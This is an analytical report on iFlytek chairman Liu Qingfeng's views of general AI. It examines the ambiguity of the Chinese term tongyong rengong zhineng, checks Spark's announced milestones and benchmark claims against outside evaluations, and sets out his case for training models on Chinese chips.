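# Liu Qingfeng's views on the path to artificial general intelligence

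## Who is Liu Qingfeng, and what does he mean by general AI?

Liu Qingfeng is a Chinese speech researcher and businessman. In 1999 he founded iFlytek (科大讯飞), a speech and language AI company in Hefei that he still chairs. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China, where in 1995 he built a speech synthesis system that won a contest of the state's 863 research programme. In *刘庆峰对话清北学子* (张, 2026), he tells students in Beijing that he gave up a plan to study abroad because leaving would have interrupted the work. He expected iFlytek to turn a profit in two or three years, but it lost money for five, recovered in 2004 and listed its shares in 2008. Since May 2023 it has also offered Spark, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

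Liu is influential in China partly because of the posts he holds. He is a deputy to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and submits policy proposals to it each March. He has also chaired the China Speech Industry Alliance and directed a national engineering centre for speech and language processing, according to M.U.S.T., the Macau university where he lectured in November 2023. His company, iFlytek (科大讯飞), built and runs the state key laboratory for cognitive intelligence, according to its *投资者关系活动记录表* (2023), a record of a meeting with investors. State-owned China Mobile is the company's largest shareholder.

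Liu also has good commercial reasons to want general AI to look near and iFlytek to look well placed for it. In October 2026 he presented iFlytek as a second option for AI developers around the world, in an interview for China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026). His speeches also reach investors, who have been disappointed. In April 2026 he told them he felt "a bit sorry" about the company's market value, then about 115 billion yuan. It had fallen to 87.8 billion by November, when 唐辰同学 reviewed his record in *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷* (2026).

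### His position before ChatGPT

Liu had a theory of AI well before large language models arrived. China Daily (2015) reported that in December 2015 he divided AI into three layers: computational intelligence, perceptive intelligence (such as seeing and hearing) and cognitive intelligence, the ability to think and understand. He said machines already rivalled or surpassed the human brain in computation and perception, but cognition was far harder. In iFlytek's view, human cognition comes from the collision of thoughts in speech and writing, "so the key is speech and language". This conclusion suited iFlytek's speech business, but the later success of language models makes it look more plausible than it would have in 2015.

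By 2018 Liu was talking about general AI by name. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) lists three routes he proposed to a breakthrough. The first was to train machines on data that would push them to learn by themselves and so move "towards general AI". The second was to combine brain science with mathematical modelling. The third was to have people and machines work together, which he called human-machine coupling. Only the first is a claim about how a machine might become general, and the third is more a view of what AI is for.

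According to Cai's *iFLYTEK CEO* (2019), Liu told the state broadcaster CGTN in April 2019 that AI had a long way to go before it became artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said AI was already smarter than people in certain areas and could take over repetitive jobs. But he said it was "barely possible for it to amend its own programming" without human help, because it could not yet match a six-year-old in what the English text calls "binary reasoning". He again called for research combining AI with brain science.

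Earlier that same month, iFlytek had done well on SQuAD 2.0, a Stanford reading test in which a system answers questions about a passage and has to recognise when the passage contains no answer. iFlytek's *ESG Report 2024* (2025) lists the result as the first time any system had passed the human average on the test. Liu still thought AGI was far away, so in 2019 he treated a good test result as evidence of progress but not of generality.

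### A phrase with two meanings

The Chinese phrase behind most of these statements is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or general-purpose. *Tongyong* can also describe a spare part that fits many machines. The phrase can therefore mean AGI in the strong sense, a system that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. It can also mean AI that serves many purposes instead of one, a standard ChatGPT already met when it was released.

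Both uses are common. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in the strong sense, but it also quotes a Beijing city plan of May 2023 that counts existing technology as general AI, calling for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems". The English term doesn't always show which sense is meant either. A Beijing municipal standard, 北京市市场监督管理局's *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范* (2026), has "Artificial General Intelligence" in its official English title, but its subject is a test of visual ability in the home. Writers who want the strong sense sometimes have to add a word. Tsinghua AIR's *大模型及其发展趋势*, for example, puts "true" general AI perhaps ten or even twenty years away.

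A rough way to test Liu's use of "general AI" is to replace the term with "a system that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks" and see whether his sentence still makes sense. His 2018 remark does, because machines that learn by themselves might well move towards such a system.

In November 2023, Liu gave a lecture in Macau titled "Progress and Typical Applications of General Artificial Intelligence Technology". The title is inaccurate, because nobody had built general AI and it therefore had no typical applications. According to M.U.S.T., Liu showed the audience speech recognition, machine translation and Spark at work in schools, so he meant AI with broad uses.

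Liu's meaning is less clear in a remark from the launch of Spark in May 2023. Zhao reported in *China's iFLYTEK unveils AI model, vows to excel ChatGPT by October* (2023) that Liu said the arrival of AGI would open up existing kinds of work and let anyone creative "become an entrepreneur" in the digital economy. The future tense suggests that AGI was still to come. But he was presenting a product, and a machine able to do virtually all cognitive work could presumably do an entrepreneur's work too. The weaker sense fits better, though "AGI" here may be the reporter's choice of English.

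iFlytek's own documents mostly lean the same way. In its filing for the first quarter of 2024, 科大讯飞 (2024) had to explain why net profit was 242 million yuan lower than a year earlier. The main reason it gave was that it was seizing the historic opportunity of general AI and investing in "general AI cognitive large models", which is to say in Spark. The opening letter of 科大讯飞's *2023年年度报告* (2024) is more guarded: the door to the era of general AI is "slowly" opening, and general AI is a long-distance run. An investor could read the filing and think of AGI while the company was describing a chatbot.

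That may not be deliberate, because the term AGI is commonly used loosely in China. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *What is AGI*, reports that Chinese companies often have no single definition of it even internally. It also reports the harsher view of Zhu Songchun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds. The scholar Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, also finds no consistent definition or measure of AGI in technical writing, and complains of overstatement in promotional writing.

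### Seven abilities and 481 task types

Liu has come closest to defining general AI by listing what it should be able to do. At the May 2023 launch, according to Zhao, he said that a general AI model should be able to perform tasks in seven areas. He named all seven that October, in remarks reported in China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023): text generation, language understanding, knowledge questions, logical reasoning, mathematics, code and multimodal ability.

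Text generation is writing on request, and at the launch Liu had Spark write company emails and make up stories. Language understanding means working out what a text means and how well it is written, which Spark demonstrated by marking a pupil's essay. Answering knowledge questions requires recalling facts, and solving reasoning problems requires drawing conclusions from the information given. A marker can usually check answers in mathematics and code by comparing a result or running a program. Multimodal ability extends the other abilities to images, sound and other material besides text. Spark did not yet fully have this ability in May 2023, and iFlytek planned multimodal input and output for the August version.

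iFlytek chose the seven abilities itself, and others have used different lists. Wang Haifeng, chief technology officer of the search company Baidu, named four abilities (understanding, generation, logic and memory) and said that the stronger they are, the closer a system is to general AI, as 环球网 reported in *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力*. Liu's list leaves out memory. It also leaves out safety, which is one of three main areas in HKU Business School's *General Language Capability Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*. iFlytek and Baidu each reported that their own model did well on the abilities they had chosen.

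iFlytek has gone further than a list, however. At a results briefing in April 2024 an investor asked when Spark would match GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was then the usual yardstick. Liu and other executives were answering, and the minutes, 科大讯飞's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2024), do not attribute replies to individuals. The reply was that Spark would show it in June 2024 in three ways:

- on international test sets that are public and neutral, since many Chinese rankings of models were publicity that somebody had paid for;
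- on an evaluation scheme whose design the state key laboratory for cognitive intelligence had led, with 7 categories and 481 types of task;
- in abilities that a model cannot acquire by drilling on test questions, such as code and mathematics.

The seven categories are presumably the seven abilities, which would give each about 69 task types. That is enough detail to be useful to engineers, because a model might write good advertisements but poor legal summaries, and a single mark for text generation would hide the difference. The exam's weakness is that iFlytek builds the model and also hosts the laboratory that led the exam's design. Public test sets partly remedy this, because outsiders can repeat the tests. The appeal to code and mathematics helps less than it might seem to, since models can train on collections of programming and mathematical problems as they can on any others.

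The executives also expected the state to issue its own test methods. In February 2025, 国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会 issued *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), a national standard for evaluating large models. Its measures fall under two headings, understanding and generation, rather than Liu's seven.

### How to read "96% of GPT-4 Turbo"

iFlytek usually reports the seven abilities as a comparison with an OpenAI model. In the same first-quarter filing, 科大讯飞 put the version of Spark from January 2024 at 96% of GPT-4 Turbo in code and at 91% of GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images, in multimodal understanding. The natural reading is a ratio:

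relative score = 100 × (Spark's score ÷ GPT-4 Turbo's score)

The 96% compares Spark with GPT-4 Turbo, so it does not mean that Spark got 96 tasks in 100 right. The sentence in the filing does not give GPT-4 Turbo's score or name a test. Both the number of tasks Spark got right and the gap between the two models depend on that score, as some invented scores show.

| GPT-4 Turbo solves | Spark, at 96% of that, solves | Spark's failures compared with GPT-4 Turbo's |
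|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 48 | 4% more |
| 80 of 100 | 76.8 | 16% more |
| 98 of 100 | 94.1 | about three times as many |

The two models would be nearly interchangeable on a hard test, but Spark would fail three times as often on an easy one, and failures matter most to someone who has to rely on the code. Liu has made much the same point about AI in general. He told the students in Beijing in 2026 that models can do 95% to 99% of the basic work, but skilled professionals have to guard the critical 1% that remains, because a fault there can bring down a whole system (张 reports that he compared it to a telephone network).

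An average over many tasks also hides how much the results vary from task to task. GPT-4 kept improving, as the executives themselves said in April 2024, so Spark's 96% of GPT-4's performance in January might be a lower percentage by June even if Spark hadn't changed. The percentage also doesn't compare Spark with human performance.

### The checklist against the human standard

AGI is usually defined by comparison with people. Hannas and colleagues say general AI has to equal or outdo people in most cognitive skills, over a broad range of tasks. Their examples include understanding images and video, continual learning (picking up new things after training has ended), planning, reasoning, transferring skills between tasks, and creativity. Liu's seven cover reasoning and, under the multimodal heading, images. Text generation perhaps includes some creativity. But his list has no separate entries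 for continual learning, planning or transferring a skill to an unfamiliar field.

The list of seven abilities is narrow even by iFlytek's own definition of AI. 科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026) defines artificial intelligence in its glossary as programs or systems that perceive, think, decide and act as people do, giving planning as an example of deciding and robot control as an example of acting. The glossary also attributes the seven abilities to Spark, and nearly all of them are forms of perceiving or thinking.

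iFlytek has also compared its systems with people. In 2015 Liu wanted a machine that could beat 80% of candidates in China's university entrance exam. The company later compared its 2019 reading score with human performance, and did the same with a 2022 result on OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense reasoning. After ChatGPT appeared, iFlytek mainly compared its model with a competitor's product. China Daily's *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models* (2023) reports that a Xinhua research centre still used a human benchmark in 2023, when it set Chinese models 500 questions and compared them with people with higher education.

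There is still a decent case for the checklist. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, nobody can show that a promise to reach it has been broken, but the public can check a promise to equal a particular model in mathematics by a particular month. Human baselines are also hard to define, because they depend on which people are tested and how much time they get. And a school or hospital choosing software mostly wants to know how it compares with the alternatives.

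The trouble comes when parity with a rival stands in for generality. The inference would have to run like this:

1. Spark matches GPT-4 on the seven abilities.
2. Any model that matches GPT-4 on the seven abilities is general.
3. Therefore Spark is general.

Testing can establish the first premise but is irrelevant to the second. If "general" means useful for many purposes, the second premise is true but uninteresting, since GPT-4 plainly was useful for many purposes. If it means AGI, the premise is false, because GPT-4 was not an AGI. Zhu Songchun made a similar point in a passage that Hannas and colleagues cite, comparing what China's large models had achieved to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Qu, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integration of cognitive tasks into artificial general intelligence test for large models* that evaluations rely mainly on specific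 tasks and datasets and lack a common framework for the many dimensions of intelligence, so they propose AGI tests that draw on cognitive science.

Liu does not draw the strong conclusion in any of the statements above. In May 2023 he defined "a general AI model", which is a kind of product, and his list is a reasonable specification for one. The list is misleading only if a listener takes the other meaning of the Chinese phrase.

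### The three levels

Liu may have a fuller definition in mind. In his Macau lecture he described "four waves" of AI development and "three levels" of AI, but M.U.S.T.'s report of the lecture does not list them. The levels are most likely the three layers of 2015: computation, perception and cognition. The lecture moved in that direction, from speech recognition and translation to understanding and reasoning, and then to what iFlytek calls cognitive large models. The letter in 科大讯飞's *2023年年度报告* (2024) likewise describes the company's history as a move from machines that can listen and speak to machines that can understand and think.

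If that is right, Spark belongs on the top level. But the levels classify AI by the kind of work it does, not by its breadth. A program that could reason well only about contract law would be on the same level as one that could reason about anything, so the levels, like the checklist, do not define generality. Liu ended the lecture on the human side of human-machine coupling, telling the students that the future belongs "to new human beings who master AI".

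## What milestones did he set for Spark, and were they met?

Liu kept most of the dates he set, and iFlytek reported success nearly every time. Spark's quality on those dates is harder to judge, because iFlytek usually chose the rival model and ran the test. The main outside check, by a university in Hong Kong, covers the October 2023 version. It supports Liu's claim that Spark had caught up with the free version of ChatGPT in Chinese, though not every part of that claim.

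| Date | Promise | Result iFlytek reported | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2023 | Better at open-ended questions, conversation and mathematics | V1.5 | No target score |
| 15 August 2023 | Better code; multimodal functions open to customers | V2.0 and a coding assistant | No target score |
| 24 October 2023 | Ahead of ChatGPT in Chinese, equal in English | V3.0 ahead of GPT-3.5 in six abilities, level in English | iFlytek; Guoyan Institute |
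| 30 January 2024 | – | V3.5 ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in language understanding and mathematics | iFlytek |
| 27 June 2024 | GPT-4's level in the first half of 2024 | V4.0 ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in five of seven abilities | iFlytek |
| 24 October 2024 | – | 4.0 Turbo ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in all seven | iFlytek |
| January and 20 April 2025 | – | X1; by April, level with OpenAI's o1 | iFlytek |
| 6 November 2025 | – | X1.5; over 95% of GPT-5, apparently across languages | iFlytek |
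| 7 September 2026 | – | X2.5, improved in code and agents | iFlytek |
| 22 October 2026 | A flagship on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in October | X2.6, "comparable" to leading models; chip undisclosed | iFlytek |

### The 2023 roadmap

Liu announced the first three milestone dates when he launched Spark on 6 May 2023, and iFlytek repeated them to investors three days later. According to 格隆匯's *科大訊飛(002230.SZ)星火大模型後續里程碑目標* (2023), the company started from the faults it saw in every pure language model. Such models were slow to take in new knowledge, attached facts to the wrong person, and made up episodes when asked about history or the classics. The June version would handle open-ended questions by looking things up with a plug-in similar to a search engine.

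iFlytek released V1.5 in June and V2.0 in August, both on the promised dates. Neither promise included a target score, which made them easy to meet. The August release came with iFlyCode, a coding assistant. Liu later said it had cut the time needed to move 200,000 lines of code from Windows to Linux to one month, down from an estimated three.

The October promise was much better because it named a rival and the result expected in each language. But the rival, ChatGPT, was changing, and by May 2023 its free version ran on GPT-3.5 while paying users could already choose GPT-4. China Daily's *iFlytek chairman* (2023) reports that on 18 May Liu expected Spark to surpass "the current version" of ChatGPT in Chinese. iFlytek later measured Spark against GPT-3.5.

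On 18 May, twelve days after Spark's launch, Liu also said that it already beat ChatGPT in text generation, knowledge questions and mathematics. He was more cautious at a business forum in late August, saying "To be honest, we still have gaps compared to it today". Pandaily's *iFLYTEK’s Liu Qingfeng* (2023) reports that at the same forum he promised to catch up by October and to match GPT-4 in the first half of 2024.

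### Why did Spark mention ChatGPT?

Within days of the launch, users who asked Spark what it was or how it was related to OpenAI often got answers that mentioned ChatGPT. Some people online concluded that Spark was a "shell", meaning a front end that passed users' questions to OpenAI's model. An investor asked about these answers on 11 May.

According to iFlytek's record of the meeting, the company said it had developed Spark itself and gave two reasons for the wrong answers. First, language models have no firm identity, and their answers tend to follow what the user suggests. One investor had sent in a screenshot of GPT output that named iFlytek as the developer of GPT-4. Second, Spark's training data contained many mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT because they were so popular. iFlytek expected the 9 June version to be much better in this respect.

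iFlytek argued against the shell theory by saying that Spark replied faster than ChatGPT and did better in text generation, knowledge questions and mathematics. The faster replies are some evidence, since a front end adds a step, but they aren't decisive because OpenAI also sold direct access to its models, which might have been faster than its busy public website. The claim about quality relies on iFlytek's own tests.

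The training-data explanation is plausible, since a model learns how to describe itself partly from text about other models. But Spark could also have learned from text that ChatGPT wrote, whether iFlytek collected it on purpose or picked it up from the web. Spark would then not be a shell, but some of what it learned would have come from OpenAI's model. iFlytek did not address that possibility, and the wrong answers alone don't show whether it happened.

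### Did V3.0 catch up with ChatGPT?

Liu released V3.0 on 24 October 2023, as promised. Li (2023) reports that by then Spark had been through four major iterations and had more than 12 million users.

iFlytek had tested the new version from 16 to 20 October. CMGM's *iFlytek Announces Collaboration with Huawei* (2023) gives the results. Spark beat GPT-3.5 in six of the seven abilities, on what appears to be the evaluation scheme led by iFlytek's own laboratory. The seventh was multimodal ability, where there was little to compare because GPT-3.5 worked only with text. In English, Spark scored 85.1% and GPT-3.5 84.3% on 48 tasks from an OpenAI test set. That is best read as a tie, which is what Liu had promised, though he admitted that Spark was slightly weaker at open-ended questions in English.

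Caixin's *Iflytek Says Its Upgraded AI Model Outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* (2023) attributes the claim in its title to the company. Liu preferred to cite an outside body, the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research, which he said had found V3.0 stronger overall than ChatGPT. China Daily describes the institute as affiliated with a research centre of China's cabinet, but does not report who commissioned the evaluation, and the remark it quotes includes no scores.

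HKU Business School published a more useful check in January 2024, an evaluation of 14 models in Chinese. The researchers collected many of the open-ended questions from ordinary users and had at least three people mark each answer. They also set more than 1,300 closed questions, some from unpublished university exams that were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

| Test in Chinese | Spark V3.0 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
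|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language ability | 72.6 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| School and university subjects | 66.7 | 33.2 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| Safety and responsibility | 66.6 | 62.7 | 59.0 | 67.3 |
| Weighted total | 69.1 | 57.4 | 70.0 | 73.7 |

Spark came fifth overall and GPT-3.5 tenth, so Liu's claim holds for the total score. But about 10.8 points of Spark's 11.7-point lead come from the subject exams. The two were level in general language ability, where Spark was better at summarising and reasoning and GPT-3.5 was much better at conversations with several turns (92 to 76). GPT-3.5's exam result is also odd, because it got 26% of the secondary-school questions right and 41% of the university ones, which suggests that something besides difficulty lowered its score.

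The total in the same table can mislead. Spark was less than a point behind GPT-4 overall, mainly because GPT-4 did badly on safety, but it was eight points behind in general language ability. Baidu's and Alibaba's models both finished above Spark. The researchers warned that their results did not carry over to English, so this evaluation cannot confirm Liu's promise about English.

### GPT-4, and a gap that would "widen again"

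At V3.0's launch in October, Liu said that Chinese models trailed GPT-4 in complex reasoning, learning quickly from a few examples, handling very long texts and processing different kinds of material together. He also said that Spark's coding still needed improvement. iFlytek's list of seven abilities has no separate category for learning from a few examples or handling long texts, so Spark could match GPT-4 on that list without closing those gaps.

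Three months later, iFlytek compared V3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model than the one it had promised to match. It claimed that V3.5 was ahead in language understanding and mathematics but behind in multimodal understanding. TechNode noted that the company had not specified its judging criteria or which modalities it had tested.

Reports of what iFlytek had claimed also differed. Live Science's *New Chinese AI model 'better than industry leader' in key metrics* (2024) reported that Spark was ahead in code and marginally ahead in multimodal tasks. The company's filing, with its 96% for code, put Spark behind in both, so the report was probably mistaken. Live Science also pointed out that there was no single standard method for comparing language models. Companies can choose among dozens of benchmarks, and their choice can change which model comes out ahead.

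In April 2024, iFlytek's executives promised investors that Spark would match GPT-4 Turbo by June. They put the gap between Chinese and American foundation models at six months to a year. According to the company's minutes, half of the year's research spending would go into keeping up.

V4.0 followed on 27 June. According to Ma (2024), in *iFlytek unveils upgraded LLM that 'outperforms GPT-4 Turbo'*, Liu said it was ahead in five of the seven abilities, all except code and multimodal ability. Dong (2024) considered the promise fulfilled, eight months after Liu made it (ten, counting from the August forum).

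That is fair if the promise was to reach roughly the level of the original GPT-4. The result looks more like a partial success against the April promise, because the executives had offered code and mathematics as part of the proof and Spark passed GPT-4 Turbo in only one of them. OpenAI also had a newer model by then, GPT-4o, which it had released six weeks earlier.

Liu also claimed that Spark ranked first in eight international benchmarks. Ma's wording, "surpassing domestic models", leaves it unclear whether Spark was first in the world or first among Chinese models. On the same day, Alibaba's Qwen-2 topped a ranking by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That ranking covered only open models, so both companies could claim a first place without contradicting each other.

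At the launch, Liu warned that the gap would "widen again" once OpenAI released GPT-5, possibly to more than a year, because GPT-5 would be larger and would train for longer on more data. Chairmen rarely predict at a product launch that the product will soon be far behind, and his doing so makes his other statements about the gap more credible. In October, iFlytek said that 4.0 Turbo had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo in all seven abilities, but GPT-4 Turbo was almost a year old by then.

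### The reasoning models and "95% of GPT-5 (high)"

In January 2025 iFlytek released X1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. It upgraded X1 on 20 April and claimed that it now matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, with 70 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. (R1 uses only about 37 billion of them at a time, so the difference in computation is much smaller.)

In 科大讯飞 (2025), a set of slides for investors, the models score within a point or two of each other on most tests, including those for code and knowledge questions. The widest spread is on AIME 2025, a set of contest problems in mathematics, where scores range from 70.0 to 79.5. iFlytek drew its own test questions at random from real user requests, which makes them realistic, but outsiders cannot repeat the test.

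The slides also include results from tests that news organisations ran in June 2025 using China's university entrance exam. Spark came first in an English writing test with 19.5 out of 20. In mathematics, Spark and DeepSeek were the only two of seven models to score above 140 out of 150, ahead of OpenAI's o3. Spark also came first in two tests of Chinese essay writing, with 53 out of 60 in one and 43 out of 60 in the other. The ten-point difference suggests that the markers had quite different standards. The tests are useful because they come from outside the company, but iFlytek chose which ones to show, and one exam covers little of what people use a model for.

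X1.5 came out on 6 November 2025. In its summary of the year, 科大讯飞 reported reaching over 95% of "GPT-5 (high)", which is GPT-5 set to reason at length. A reader could easily take this to mean that X1.5 was almost as good as GPT-5. The Chinese sentence doesn't quite say that:

- One clause describes X1.5 and says that it matches the industry's leading level with half the parameters. It names no rival.
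- After a semicolon, the next clause says that multilingual ability covers more than 130 languages, with overall performance at over 95% of GPT-5 (high).

The 95% probably describes how well Spark works across those languages. Taibo's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025) supports this reading, since it also ties the figure to multilingual capability. "Overall performance" could have the broader meaning, but iFlytek gave no breakdown by ability to support it. The article also gives a figure of 93%, which compares X1.5's efficiency with that of international competitors, not the quality of its answers.

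HKU Business School had tested 36 models on reasoning in Chinese that August. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, ranked first, just ahead of the newly released GPT-5, and models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were also near the top. By then a Chinese model could plausibly match GPT-5 on a test in Chinese, but that is weak evidence about Spark.

### Counting the months

One way to measure Liu's progress is to count the months between an OpenAI model's release and iFlytek's claim that Spark had matched it. GPT-3.5 reached the public in ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and iFlytek released Spark V3.0, which it said matched GPT-3.5, almost 11 months later, on 24 October 2023. The same calculation for later models shows a trend.

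| OpenAI model | Public release | Spark version | Months | What the claim covered | Newer OpenAI model already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 November 2022 | V3.0, 24 October 2023 | 11 | Six abilities, plus English | GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | V4.0, 27 June 2024 | 8 | Five of seven abilities | GPT-4o |
| o1 (preview) | 12 September 2024 | X1, 20 April 2025 | 7 | Overall results | o3 |
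| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | X1.5, 6 November 2025 | 3 | 95%, apparently across languages | None |

The lag seems to fall from 11 months to three, and GPT-5 doesn't seem to have widened it despite Liu's prediction that it would, but this may be because the company claimed less. The first row concerns six abilities and a score above GPT-3.5's, while the last probably concerns a single ability and a score below GPT-5's.

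The lag depends just as much on which rival model is chosen. If V4.0 is compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, the model Liu had promised to match, the lag is 15 months instead of eight. If X1 is compared with the full version of o1, released in December 2024, its lag drops from seven months to about four and a half. And o3 had come out four days before iFlytek announced that X1 was level with o1. The trend may be real, but these figures are not enough to establish it. The same people would need to run the same tests on each pair of models.

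### X2.5 and X2.6

iFlytek's latest claims are harder to check because they name no OpenAI model. 赵 (2026), in *讯飞星火X2.5发布，重点提升代码与智能体能力*, reports that X2.5, released on 7 September 2026, concentrated on code and on agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It has 293 billion parameters and uses 30 billion at a time. X2.6 followed on 22 October at the same size, and can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

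At the launch, Liu said that X2.6 measured up to advanced international models, as 界面's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”* (2026) reports. The company called it "comparable to leading industry systems" on several benchmarks, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026). Liu added that Spark performs better in schools, hospitals, courts and other real settings than its public scores suggest. That could well be true, given iFlytek's long experience in those fields, but it also gives him a way to discount poor scores. 澎湃新闻's launch report, *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026), gives one figure from real use: more than 14,000 teachers rated iFlytek's teaching assistant 4.7 for satisfaction, against 4.0 for the best competitor. Teachers' satisfaction depends on the whole product, so it is only indirect evidence about the model.

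The most specific results are for X2.6-4B, a small version that runs on a user's own device and sends harder tasks to the large model. Liu said that it could complete 41.9% of agent tasks without help, compared with 12.8% for typical models of its kind, and that he was aiming for over 60%. iFlytek also reported that the system now chose correctly between device and cloud 96.1% of the time, up from 81.2%, according to AI云科技汇's *星火X2.6、Agent OS、星辰TaaS首发亮相，科大讯飞加速AI走向产业生产力* (2026). 吕 (2026) points out in *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息* that the company did not explain how it had calculated the share of tasks completed. The 41.9% figure is hard to interpret without information about how difficult the tasks were.

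吕 also recalls that in April 2026 iFlytek said it planned to release a flagship model in October on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. iFlytek released X2.6 in October but did not disclose which chip it had used, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept that promise. They can at least test the small 4B version, which is open source. Global Times reports that iFlytek open-sourced all of X2.6, but AI云科技汇 mentions only the 4B version.

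## What does he think progress towards general AI requires?

Liu has come to see general AI mainly as a problem of computing power, especially computing power that the United States cannot cut off. In 2018 and 2019 he was instead calling for brain science, and in May 2023 his company was talking about faults in the language models themselves. In October 2026 he told National Business Daily that the past year had brought no big breakthrough in how developers train models, and that models had improved because they were larger and had more good data to learn from.

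### Looking things up

The three faults iFlytek named in May 2023 were stale knowledge, mixed-up facts and invented content. All three come from how a language model stores what it has learned. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, and leaves no separate record of facts to check. The model therefore has no information about events after its training and can confuse two people who appear in similar sentences. It also produces plausible answers even when it hasn't learned the relevant facts.

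The search plug-in that iFlytek promised for June is a form of retrieval. The system searches for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This works well against outdated knowledge, because updating a search index is far cheaper than retraining a model. It also helps with mixed-up facts if the search finds the right passage. Invented facts are harder to prevent, since the model can still misread a passage or fill a gap in it.

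Retrieval has since become standard in the industry, so iFlytek was right that it would be useful. But it mostly supplies facts and does little for reasoning or mathematics, so it made Spark a better product without bringing it much closer to AGI.

### Why he insists on Chinese chips

In the letter that opens its annual report for 2023, 科大讯飞 claimed that only a platform under one's own control allows one to keep the initiative in general AI over the long run. This claim now dominates Liu's account. The sentence does not specify whose initiative it means, but it comes in a passage about making China strong in science and technology, and Liu argues it for both the company and the country.

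The worry is that iFlytek can't count on buying Nvidia's best chips. The United States has put the company on its Entity List twice, according to 科大讯飞, so American companies need a licence to sell to it. The first listing, in October 2019, was over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei launched Feixing-1 (飞星一号), a platform of about ten thousand Chinese-made chips that they presented as the first of its kind. A joint team of several hundred people worked on its operator library, the small programs that carry out basic steps such as multiplying matrices. These programs have to suit the chip, and Nvidia's customers get most of them ready-made. 唐辰同学 reports that Liu often stresses that other companies adapt their models to Chinese chips only for inference (running a finished model), while iFlytek also uses the chips for training. Training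 is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks.

iFlytek says that it has since solved three training problems on domestic computing, meaning Chinese chips and the software for them:

- **GPT-style training (2023).** The model learns by predicting the next word fragment across a huge body of text. Each chip handles a share of the work, and all of them have to combine their corrections at every step, so one slow link holds up the rest.
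- **Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought (January 2025, for X1).** The model writes out long solutions and training rewards the ones that end in a correct answer. Solutions vary greatly in length, so many chips can sit idle while others finish. iFlytek reports raising efficiency from 30% to 84%.
- **Mixture-of-experts models (November 2025, for X1.5).** The model consists of many smaller networks, and a router picks a few of them for each word fragment. This saves calculation but adds traffic between chips. Efficiency rose from 30% to 93%.

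唐辰同学 does not say what these percentages are measured against. They probably compare Chinese chips with a similar Nvidia system rather than with the chips' own theoretical peak, because even well-run training on Nvidia chips usually reaches only about half of their peak. If so, a job that takes 30 days on Nvidia's chips would once have taken 100 days on Chinese ones. It would now take 36 days for long chains of thought or 32 for a mixture-of-experts model.

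iFlytek also calls Spark the only mainstream general model in China trained entirely on domestic computing hardware. By "mainstream" it means ranked in the top ten by app downloads or by share of the tender market. The claim depends on that definition, because Huawei has trained its Pangu models on its own chips.

### Four parts of full-stack control

In the October 2026 interview, Liu told National Business Daily that "full-stack" control has four parts:

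1. Chinese chips for training as well as inference.
2. Full command of the algorithms, and the ability to keep improving them.
3. The ability to collect, clean and manage data, without depending purely on outside data for distillation (training a model on another model's output).
4. Hardware and software designed together for particular industries.

He said that only training on domestic computing gives real control, allows exports to the world and removes the risk of a foreign stranglehold.

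The first part sets iFlytek apart, since DeepSeek or Alibaba could reasonably claim to have the second and third. The fourth is a strength of iFlytek's but not obviously a requirement for general AI, since a laboratory could presumably build it without designing classroom screens.

Even with full-stack control, iFlytek still depends on Huawei. The company also works with the chipmaker Hygon and others, according to Times Weekly, but it tries not to split a training job across different kinds of chip because that would slow the training down. Liu is less insistent on Chinese chips when he talks to foreign customers. He told China Daily that iFlytek's system can train on both Nvidia's platforms and Chinese ones.

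### What it costs

Liu acknowledged in the same October interview that Chinese chips still trail in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Developers also share few resources for training on them, because most companies use them only for inference. As an example, he said a complex mathematical task that takes a month to validate on Nvidia chips might be only 80% complete after half a year on Chinese chips. He named no experiment, so this comparison is best treated as an informed impression.

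This figure and the 93% efficiency probably describe different stages, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Once engineers have tuned a method for Chinese chips, it runs nearly as fast as on Nvidia's. They have to tune each new method first, and 唐辰同学 says this takes three to six months for each major algorithm that appears abroad.

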